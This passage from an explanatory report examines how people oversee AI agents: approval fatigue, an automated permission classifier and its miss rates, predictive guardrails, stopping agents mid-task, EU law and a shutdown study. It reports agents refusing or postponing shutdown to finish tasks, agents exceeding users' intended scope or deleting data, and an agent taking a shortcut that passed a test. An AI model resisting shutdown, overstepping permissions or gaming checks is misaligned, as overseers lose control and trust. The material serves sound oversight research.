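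Now suppose that an error becomes visible only 30 steps after it happens. Every error then runs for an extra 30 steps, which adds 0.01 × 30 × 1 = 0.3 minutes per step and brings the total to 0.5. The added time doesn't depend on *n*, so the best interval is still 20 steps. Checking more often can't reduce the 0.3 minutes, and the extra checks would take more time than they save.

Changing the work itself helps. If holding periods cut the loss for each step an error goes undetected to a quarter of a minute, the best interval doubles to 40 steps and the total, which includes the loss from errors becoming visible late, falls from 0.5 to 0.175. Making errors visible sooner helps for the same reason.

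The calculation assumes that damage builds up evenly. That is reasonable when an agent misreads a rule and spoils one record after another, but not when $6,000 is lost all at once at 18:00. A large irreversible step therefore needs its own approval, wherever it falls between checks.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) present a more detailed model and test it with people. In the model, each step has its own chance of success, and an error makes every later step wrong too. A user who finds a bad result goes back to the last confirmed step, reads forward to the first mistake and corrects it, and the agent repeats the work from there. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the expected total time. It places checks closer together where the agent is unreliable. In a five-step example, once the user has confirmed step 1,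 the model places checks after steps 2 and 3, where the risk of error is high or has just been high, and then none until step 5.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The agent got about nine steps in ten right. Checks scheduled by the model reduced the average completion time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The benefit depended heavily on where the error was. The checks shortened completion time by about 29% when the error came early and only about 2% when it came in the middle, and they lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

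The participants weren't offered checks at regular intervals, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model's timing rather than from having any intermediate check at all. The model also counts only time, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and it assumes the agent can simply redo a bad step. They suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

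### How people supervise in practice

People don't follow any such schedule. In usage data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. People seem to start by approving each action, then move towards watching and interrupting.

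People are less often involved in an agent's work when the task is complex. Among calls made through Anthropic's public interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. One plausible reason for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

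People can also approve an action without examining it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are presumably harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. More worrying is a study of 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

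The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session is hard to explain without fatigue, and it weakens the case for adding more prompts to make a long run safer.

Users are much more willing to object to a plan, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections may reflect preferences rather than errors, because a plan also gives people more to have opinions about. But the rate still suggests that reviewing plans is a better use of attention. In the shop, the overseer could have approved the discount rule and ten sample refunds before the agent queued any. That would have taken a few minutes and given the overseer a much better chance of spotting the misreading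 than the 400th request to refund $15 did.

Reading an agent's record carefully is also difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, an agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

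The second study tried different summaries of the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks weren't identical. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. For the third study, the researchers built an improved display around the list. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77% with it, 73% without). They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the display and 3.6 without it.

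These misses change how often to check, because the earlier calculation assumed that a check finds every visible error. If each check finds only half of them, and the misses are independent, the best interval in the example falls from 20 steps to about 12 and the overhead rises from 0.2 minutes per step to 0.35. In practice the misses probably aren't independent, because someone who found the process reasonable at one check is likely to find it reasonable at the next. If so, more frequent checks help less than the formula implies.

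### Automated approval

The obvious response to tired human approvers is to have a model approve actions instead. In Claude Code this is called auto mode, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283. The February figures on approvals and interruptions date from when Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so they may no longer describe typical behaviour.

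Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, need no approval. Neither do edits to files inside the project, because people can review those later through version control. A classifier model decides whether to allow any other action. Its quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about what the first flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness refers the decision to a person.

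The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. They missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

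An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the classifier on 253 actions where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a miss rate well above 17%, partly because edits to project files bypass the classifier. This exemption matters particularly for delayed effects, because an edit to a configuration file or build script may do nothing until another system runs it, perhaps days later. By then there may be no call from the agent for the classifier to inspect. Restoring the file through version control would not undo the effects of having run it.

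The newer version did much better than people in the August study. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. It blocked 800 that people had approved and allowed only six that people had blocked. Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. If misses were independent, an agent that attempted six such commands would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the classifier.

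Some outside evidence suggests that reading commands has limits no matter who reads them. Auto mode was among the six systems that did much worse than Caper when the harm was hidden inside a tool, although Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier. When they kept Claude Code and replaced its classifier with Caper's trial run, harmful outcomes fell to 6.9%.

Anthropic compares auto mode with what typical users do, and by that standard the case for it seems strong. But Anthropic said in its original description that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully examines every action.

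### Who has to catch the error

Anthropic concludes from its usage data that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It puts more weight on "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The evidence on fatigue supports its objection to such rules, since a rule that leads people to approve thousands of actions without reading them would provide little oversight beyond a record of the approvals.

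Experienced users interrupt more often, but the data don't show whether they do so in time. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In these cases users were responding to something they could see, but a job scheduled for 02:00 doesn't look slow or stuck at 9:40. Monitoring is therefore weakest for pending effects, where early intervention would be most valuable.

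*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, argues that developers rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the means to do so. To intervene in time, a user has to understand what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers tend to provide a way to intervene, such as a pause button or a confirmation prompt, because that is easier than producing a usable account of the agent's work. The user then becomes a "liability sponge" or a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely.

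In their fieldwork in a biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to measure how the walking speed of a group of flies changed when a light came on. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic test, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's procedure. No approval prompt would have caught it, since an ordinary user with a deadline would very likely have approved the answer.

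Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share the responsibility. Builders would make it possible to trace each part of a result to the steps that produced it. Deployers would give named people the time, training and authority to stop an agent, and would secure access to its records before anything went wrong. Passi and Singh don't test whether this reduces harm, and it would cost much more than a prompt. Under both positions, a click on every action is not adequate supervision. They differ mainly over how much a company still owes the user after it has removed the prompts.

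Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To follow that advice, users have to know which changes are high-stakes, and PocketOS didn't know that its token could delete anything.

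## Forecasting harm before an action is taken

Approvers, whether people or models, mostly judge an action by what they can see when the agent proposes it. This works badly when an action looks fine at first but causes trouble later. A predictive guardrail forecasts an action's consequences before the action runs and may block it. The forecast comes from a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after a given action. In several recent guardrails, the world model is just a language model instructed to make these predictions.

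*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an observed case in which an agent has to set up a software project that needs a different version of Python from the one the computer uses. Unless told to create a separate environment for the project, the agent may change the computer's own version. The project then runs, so the change looks successful, but the computer's package manager and other important services that depend on the old version stop working. Recovery can require reinstalling the operating system.

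A checker that looks only at the current screen and the proposed action will probably approve the action, because it solves the problem shown there. Chen and colleagues call such checkers reactive. A reactive checker could still catch the mistake if someone had written a rule against changing the system's Python, so forecasting matters most for harms that nobody has thought to prohibit.

### How SafePred works

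SafePred oversees agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. It works in five steps:

1. Before the task starts, a language model turns safety documents into a list of policies and merges the duplicates. SafePred adds a general policy that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action. The world model receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the policies, the current plan and up to seven recent steps.
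3. The world model writes two forecasts. The short-term forecast covers what will change on the screen. The long-term forecast covers how the action will affect the rest of the task, including any obstacle that would be hard to undo.
4. The world model lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is no higher than a threshold (0.7 in the published examples), the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else, which goes through the same process.

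In one example, an agent had written a script and was about to run it with administrator rights, which would bring up a password prompt. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" into the prompt, and flagged the risk that a made-up credential like this could end up in a log or a saved script. The risk score was 0.8, so SafePred blocked the action. On its next attempt, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

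Chen and colleagues made the long-term forecast a short piece of text rather than a simulation of later steps, because step-by-step predictions tend to drift from what really happens. But the forecast doesn't have to include a date, and most of the questions in the world model's instructions are about progress on the current task. The instructions cover damage that appears after the task is finished mainly through a question about irreversible changes.

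Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent running GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the share of runs that complied with the safety policies rose from 87% to 99%, and the share of completed tasks from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which hides malicious instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, reached about 93% compliance on both. SafePred and HarmonyGuard each roughly tripled the average running time.

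The evidence on delayed harm is much thinner. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk, such as editing a start-up file or sending out a confidential spreadsheet. The agent already complied on 93.2% of them without any guardrail, which is 41 of the 44. SafePred's perfect score is therefore an improvement of three tasks. A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also achieved perfect compliance, although the agent then completed only one task. (The 35.0% completion rate listed for SafePred on these tasks is impossible with 44 tasks and matches its figure for the whole benchmark, so it is probably an error.)

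In those tasks, a language model judged whether each run had complied with the policies, and no one waited to see whether harm followed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks "lack representations of delayed or cumulative harms". Their results are good evidence that SafePred makes an agent follow written policies more often, but they don't show how many delayed harms it would prevent.

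### Training a guard to anticipate

SafePred can use an existing model as its forecaster. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically for forecasting. In one example, an agent sets up a lighting tool for game development that works with a particular version of the graphics driver. Later, the agent plans to install a newer driver to train an AI model. The update would break the lighting tool, but a guard has to connect the update with the much earlier setup to foresee this.

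Xiong and colleagues trained the guard with a method called JANUS. They had simulated agents use simulated tools to produce thousands of runs, then split the runs at important decisions. GPT-5.5 labelled the part before each split and summarised what came after it, producing 75,180 examples. The guard learned from these to summarise what the agent will probably do next, then use that summary and the log so far to label the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the unsafe label stops the agent.

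During training, each predicted summary earns a reward

*r* = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness.

Similarity measures how closely the summary matches what happened next in the recorded run, and usefulness measures how well the guard labels the run after reading the summary. With λ = 0.5, the two count equally. The usefulness term discourages summaries that are mostly accurate but omit the one tool call that causes the harm.

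Xiong and colleagues call the resulting guard VANGUARD. Averaged over four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or agents acted unsafely in 39.7% of test cases without a guard, 23.0% with other defences and 7.1% with VANGUARD. On the one benchmark where they also tested the agent on harmless tasks, it completed 68% of them with or without VANGUARD.

The forecast seems to help. On three of the benchmarks, the failure rate rose from 7.2% to 12.3% when VANGUARD had to judge without first writing a forecast. Replacing the forecast with a summary of what really happened next lowered the rate only to 5.2%, so better forecasts could have prevented few of the remaining failures. But VANGUARD needs to see much of a run. When it could see only the first quarter, the failure rate was 28.0%, compared with about 43% without a guard, so more than half of the protection came from evidence that appeared later.

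Language-model forecasters are also slow, because they have to read a growing log before every action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) replaces the log with a compact risk state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the guard updates after each step. When the agent proposes an action, a small neural network predicts how the state will change and produces one score for immediate danger and another for risk that is building up. The guard then passes, holds or blocks the action. A decision takes about 25 milliseconds on average, compared with at least seven seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

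To train the build-up score, Lin and colleagues gave each step before a hazardous action a target value. For a step *k* steps before the hazard, the target is

*y* = e^(−(*k* − 1)/1.5) for *k* = 1, 2 or 3,

and zero for anything earlier. The targets are therefore 1, 0.51 and 0.26. A step taken four steps before the harm counts as carrying no build-up risk at all.

DreamGuard performed best on SafetyDrift, the dataset Lin and colleagues also trained it on. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs.

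The dataset behind *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) may make early warning look easier than it is. It contains 357 runs in which harmless-looking steps could add up to a violation. For example, an agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and then emails a summary that includes the raw data. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the first step would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms in 12% of safe runs. The paper's forecasting monitor caught 94.7% of violations in its test runs, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%.

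DreamGuard raised fewer false alarms than that, so it has probably learned to recognize more than the type of task. Still, an early warning on this dataset is weak evidence that it foresaw harm. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark made up mostly of immediate dangers, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

Lin and colleagues also ran several guards alongside a working agent on 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones. Compared with using no guard, DreamGuard raised the safety rate on the unsafe cases from 19% to 73% and lowered the completion rate on the harmless tasks from 94% to 90%. With SafePred, the safety rate was 42% and the completion rate was 67%. SafePred's results were far below what Chen and colleagues reported, but these were tool-calling tasks, and SafePred is designed for agents that work through a screen.

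### Testing whether the forecast does the work

A higher safety score after someone adds a guardrail doesn't show that the forecasts were good, or that the agent used them. In November, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested these questions separately. They compared three conditions:

- With no prediction, the agent works without a world model.
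- With optional prediction, the agent can ask a world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
- With enforced prediction, the harness sends eligible actions to the world model and blocks any that it rates too risky. The agent then revises the action, and the revision goes through the same gate.

Each of four models acted as both the agent and its own world model. One set of tasks came from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes 210 tasks that use mock services in areas such as finance and healthcare. The safety score falls when an agent uses tools, opens records or shares information without permission, even if its final answer is correct. The completion score gives partial credit. The other set, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks.

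The table gives the scores on the digital tasks, out of 100, in the order no prediction, optional prediction and enforced prediction.

| Model | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

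Enforced prediction raised the safety score for all four models, but GLM lost 8.4 points of task completion and GPT lost 4.7. Optional prediction made little difference or made things worse. Small differences may be due to chance, because Qwen scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three separate baselines without prediction. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen a different model as its forecaster, enforced prediction gained only about three or four points instead of eight.

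To weigh the safety gains against the lost work, Liu and colleagues multiply safety by a measure made up mostly of task completion, so that an agent can't score well by doing nothing. Multiplying just the two scores in the table approximates this. The result is higher with enforced prediction for every model, rising from 0.64 to 0.70 for Qwen and by 0.02 or 0.03 for the others. So the digital results support a modest benefit, despite the study's title. The household results were worse. The share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models, though only slightly for two of them.

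Enforced prediction used an average of 850,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per digital task. This was 6.3 times as many as without prediction, compared with about three times as many on the household tasks.

Optional forecasts may have failed partly because agents seldom requested them. The four models consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in at most 16% of household runs. After consulting it on a digital task, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but at most 20% of cases counted as a correction from an unsafe action to a safe one.

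Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues found something similar with older models in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026). Some agents used an optional simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and access to it sometimes made performance worse. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so inaccurate forecasts can't explain the result. The agents were bad at deciding when to simulate and how to use the forecasts.

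A forecast can also give false reassurance. In one of Zhao and colleagues' digital runs, an agent was about to submit a compliance report and noted that the filing was irreversible. It consulted the world model, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The evaluator then recorded a violation of an access rule.

In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned a suggestion to switch off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model detected the same live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

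### Missed risks at longer horizons

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues gave seven forecasting models recorded runs and had them predict whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The furthest action they had to predict was the sixth on the digital tasks and the third on the household tasks, counting the current action as the first.

They measured recall, which is the share of risky actions that the forecaster flags. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are harmless. If five actions in 100 are risky, a forecaster that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

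Several models' recall dropped sharply for actions after the current one, even where their accuracy did not. For Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, recall was lower at every later action than at the first, whichever form of prediction and policy information it used. The decline wasn't always steady, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, lost less recall than most.

### Why an inverted forecast can look safe

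In the most revealing test, Zhao and colleagues kept the enforced gate but reversed the world model's forecasts, so the gate admitted actions the model had predicted to be dangerous and blocked those it had predicted to be harmless. If the guardrail depended on good forecasts, this change should have made it much worse.

Instead, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, from 85.1 with the original forecasts, while its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Gemini's results showed the same pattern more strongly, with a perfect safety score and a completion score of 4.7.

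The likely explanation is that most proposed actions are harmless, so an inverted gate blocks most of the work, and an agent that does little breaks few rules. Blocking also raised weak agents' scores in tests of the gate that searched for inverse actions. A safety score alone therefore can't establish that a guardrail predicted harm, because a guardrail can raise the score simply by blocking actions.

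With the original forecasts, Qwen became safer and still completed nearly as much of its work, so ordinary predictive guardrails may do more than obstruct the agent. Some of the safety gain may come from good forecasts, and some from making the agent reconsider. A gate that blocked the same number of actions at random would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast's explanation with unrelated text. Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion score fell to 71.9. They take this as evidence that agents don't faithfully use a forecast's content. But the world model's original verdict stayed in place, so the gate could still block actions the world model had rated as risky. The explanation seems to have mainly helped Qwen find another way to finish the task. With Gemini, the same change lowered both scores.

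Finally, they replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts. Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and it completed slightly more work. Accurate information about the next action can help some agents considerably, but it can't rule out violations later in the run.

### Steps and days

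Papers on predictive guardrails often use the term "long-horizon", but they generally count the horizon in agent steps. SafetyDrift's runs average 8.3 steps, and none is longer than 25. DreamGuard's training targets go back at most three steps before the hazard, and the longest forecast in the November study was five actions ahead.

An agent's steps don't take a fixed amount of time. In the hypothetical shop, the agent's next five actions after 9:40 might be five more emails, all sent within a minute. The refunds settle at 18:00 and the scheduled job runs at 02:00, perhaps after the agent has taken its last step, so even a perfect forecast of its next five actions could miss both.

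The two kinds of forecast also require different knowledge. To predict an agent's fifth action from now, a world model has to predict the four choices before it. Forecasting a pending effect doesn't require predicting the agent's choices, because the effect will occur even if the agent does nothing more. The shop's scheduler already lists what will run and when. Some effects that are many hours away may therefore be easier to forecast than the agent's next few actions, and the poor recall in the November study doesn't show how well models would forecast such effects.

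None of these tests measures delayed harm. Liu and colleagues, for example, score a run as soon as the agent finishes, so their evaluation, like ROGUE-AI's, can miss what a scheduled job does later. A suitable test would let the agent finish, move a simulated clock forward by a day or a month, run the scheduled jobs, settle the payments and then score the result.

A longer test still wouldn't give the forecaster facts that are missing from its input. General knowledge of computers is enough to predict that changing the system's Python will break other software, but predicting what the PocketOS deletion would destroy required knowing that the hosting company kept the backups on the same volume.

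## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Approval gates and forecasts both let some mistakes through, so an overseer will sometimes discover one while the agent is still working. The overseer can then stop the agent, but that won't necessarily stop work already under way in other systems.

An overseer can stop an agent by having the harness stop running the model or by sending the agent a message telling it to stop. Using the harness is more reliable because it works whether or not the agent would have agreed, but the agent then can't finish its current step or report what it has left behind. A message works only if the agent complies, but it gives the agent a chance to do both before stopping.

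### What a stop command has to reach

In the hypothetical shop, the agent's work at 9:40 is in six places. The table shows what happens in each if the overseer halts only the model.

| Where the work is | After the model halts at 9:40 | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It requests nothing more, so the other 600 customers get no email or refund | The halt itself |
| A tool call already sent | The email to customer 401 may go out anyway | Usually nothing |
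| Calls waiting in the harness | The harness may still run them | Clearing the queue |
| The helper agent | It carries on | Halting it too, along with any helpers it has started |
| The scheduler | The job reapplies the discount at 02:00 | Deleting the job |
| The payment company | $6,000 settles at 18:00 | Cancelling or pausing the refunds before then |

Halting the model is still well worthwhile because it prevents the remaining 600 refunds. At $15 each, they would have totaled $9,000, more than the agent has already queued.

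Stopping an agent doesn't recall a request it has already sent, even if the connection is closed. Suppose the stop command arrives just after the harness has passed on the request for email 401. The mail service may have sent the email but not yet confirmed it, in which case the log shows a call with no result. Anyone who later restarts the agent from that log may send the email twice or, worse, pay a refund twice. A common precaution is to give each request its own reference number, so that the outside service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In the PocketOS case, halting the agent would have been useless once it had sent the deletion request.

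Waiting calls are easier to deal with, provided someone has planned for them. A model can ask for many tool calls in one reply. If the shop's agent had asked for 25 emails at once and the harness had sent ten, a halt that affected only the model would leave the other 15 in the queue. Stopping helpers requires a record of which agent started which, because each helper has its own context and may not learn that its parent has stopped. The developer's 23-hour run described earlier had 22 helpers.

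An overseer who can't find everything the agent has started can revoke its credentials, the passwords and access tokens it uses. This blocks any process that still depends on them, including helpers nobody knew about. But a payment company will still settle refunds it has already accepted, and a scheduler may run a job under its own account. If the agent's credentials are the quickest way to cancel the refunds, revoking them first slows the cancellation.

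### Choosing the moment to halt

An immediate halt stops the work at whatever point it has reached. In the shop, where the agent queues a refund for each customer and then sends an email, the worst result is that one customer gets money without an explanation. A halt could do more harm when an agent is moving records between two databases. If the agent deletes each batch from the old database before writing it to the new one, stopping between those steps could leave the batch in neither.

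The alternative is to let the agent continue to the next safe point, a moment between steps when no unit of work is half done. This avoids the half-finished unit but allows more of the mistake to happen. Suppose the agent completes *r* units a minute, each wrong unit costs *d*, the next safe point is *t* minutes away, and repairing a half-finished unit would cost *h*. Waiting is worthwhile only if

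*rtd* < *h*.

Suppose an agent handles ten customers a minute and each wrong refund costs $15. If there is a safe point after every customer, waiting for the next safe point takes at most six seconds and costs at most $15. If safe points come only after batches of 100, the wait could last ten minutes and cost $1,500, whereas an immediate halt would leave one customer to sort out by hand. So developers should put safe points close together, and an overseer should set a time limit in case the agent never reaches one. When an agent is deleting things it shouldn't, waiting does so much damage that an immediate halt is nearly always better.

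To deal with the refunds and the 02:00 job, the overseer can halt the main task and then let the agent clean up using only a few listed actions. In the shop, the list might include pausing the refunds the agent queued, deleting the job it created, stopping its helper and writing down which customers it has emailed. The list would not include sending corrections or editing prices. The harness can enforce the list by refusing every other call that would change something.

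Clean-up uses the details in the agent's context, but it relies on an agent that has just misread a rule. The agent might cancel refunds that some customers are owed, so pausing them is better than cancelling them. It might also treat the permission as a chance to finish the job, or remove records that the overseer needs to work out what happened. A cautious overseer could have the agent write the list and have a person pause the refunds. The shop has time for that because the refunds won't settle for more than eight hours, but it wouldn't if they settled at 9:45. Reversing completed steps is a separate and larger job.

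### Safe halts in law and developer policy

European law already has a version of this requirement. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee an AI system classed as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't define a safe state.

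It also doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

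Even then, many agents will fall outside it. The high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that corrects prices and issues refunds for a shop probably wouldn't count. For systems that do count, much will depend on how regulators read "safe state". The article refers to the system coming to a halt, so a company could argue that stopping the agent cleanly is enough, even if $6,000 is about to leave through someone else's payment system. A broader reading would include the effects the agent had already set in motion, which fits the article's stated aim of minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A technical standard may eventually settle this. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI agency, listed one on logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development in its non-binding December guide.

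*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, compares Claude to a surgeon who has concerns about an operation and should decline to perform it rather than stop partway through. Claude should likewise raise its concerns before starting a task, because incomplete work can sometimes do more harm than finishing the task or never starting it. In the shop, the agent would ask about an unclear discount rule at 9:00, before there were any refunds.

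The surgeon comparison is about an agent's own doubts. When Anthropic tells Claude to pause or stop, Askell and Carlsmith want it to comply and express any disagreement. They argue that this "null action" is rarely harmful and that the ability to invoke it is an important safety mechanism. This is in some tension with the surgeon comparison, which depends on stopping midway being dangerous. Both can be right if most tasks are safe to abandon and a few are not. An agent could respect both by stopping when told and immediately reporting what it has left unfinished, which is roughly what an overseer would want at 9:40.

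The constitution describes intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models' behaviour may not always match them.

### Whether agents stop when told to

In theory, almost any goal gives an agent some reason to resist shutdown, because it can't complete its task once it has been shut down. In some earlier shutdown experiments, models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work, but such experiments mostly relied on a small number of specially built scenarios. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a method that can turn any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test.

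The method cuts a recording partway through, inserts a request to stop and records the model's next response. Biyani and colleagues used 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults to fix in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with programming agents). They tried each of six requests, from a plain order to stop to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, at ten points in each recording. With seven models, that made 63,000 tests.

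The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown or reject it. It could also first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Postponing, rejecting and carrying on with the task all counted as refusals. Agents refused in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below about 0.3% in every setting, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. The three settings used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the kind of work doesn't fully explain the differences between them.

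Those rates leave out replies in which the agent neither stopped nor clearly continued, such as empty or garbled ones. If these count as failures too, the agent did not register a stop in 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3% of tests respectively. Many of these replies may be formatting errors, but an overseer relying on a message would still not know whether the agent had stopped.

Some of the refusals are also less alarming than they seem. On SWE-chat, in 18.5% of the refusals with a usable explanation, the agent agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" command to do it. This was especially common after the plain order to stop, which Qwen refused 18.2% of the time.

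Agents explicitly postponed or rejected the shutdown in only 17% of refusals on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench. In most of the other refusals, they just issued the next command. An overseer who has sent a stop message should watch for further tool calls, since the agent may never say that it disagrees.

### The wish to finish

Biyani and colleagues had a separate model sort the refusals by the reason the agent gave. In about half of the refusals on SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason. In 14.4% it said the work was nearly finished, and in 12.0% it put the task ahead of the order. On SWE-chat, the agent put the task first in 25.8% of refusals. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the refusals came after a signature check had confirmed who sent the request.

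Stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, but the effect of the wording is consistent with them. The refusal rate was lowest in all three settings when agents were told that their task had been cancelled and their changes wouldn't be used, which leaves little reason to finish. On SWE-bench, the rate was highest for the token-budget warning, which some agents treated as a deadline. After one such warning, Kimi hurried to apply its fix before the budget ran out. The six requests differ in several ways at once, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, an overseer loses nothing by telling the agent that the remaining work is no longer wanted.

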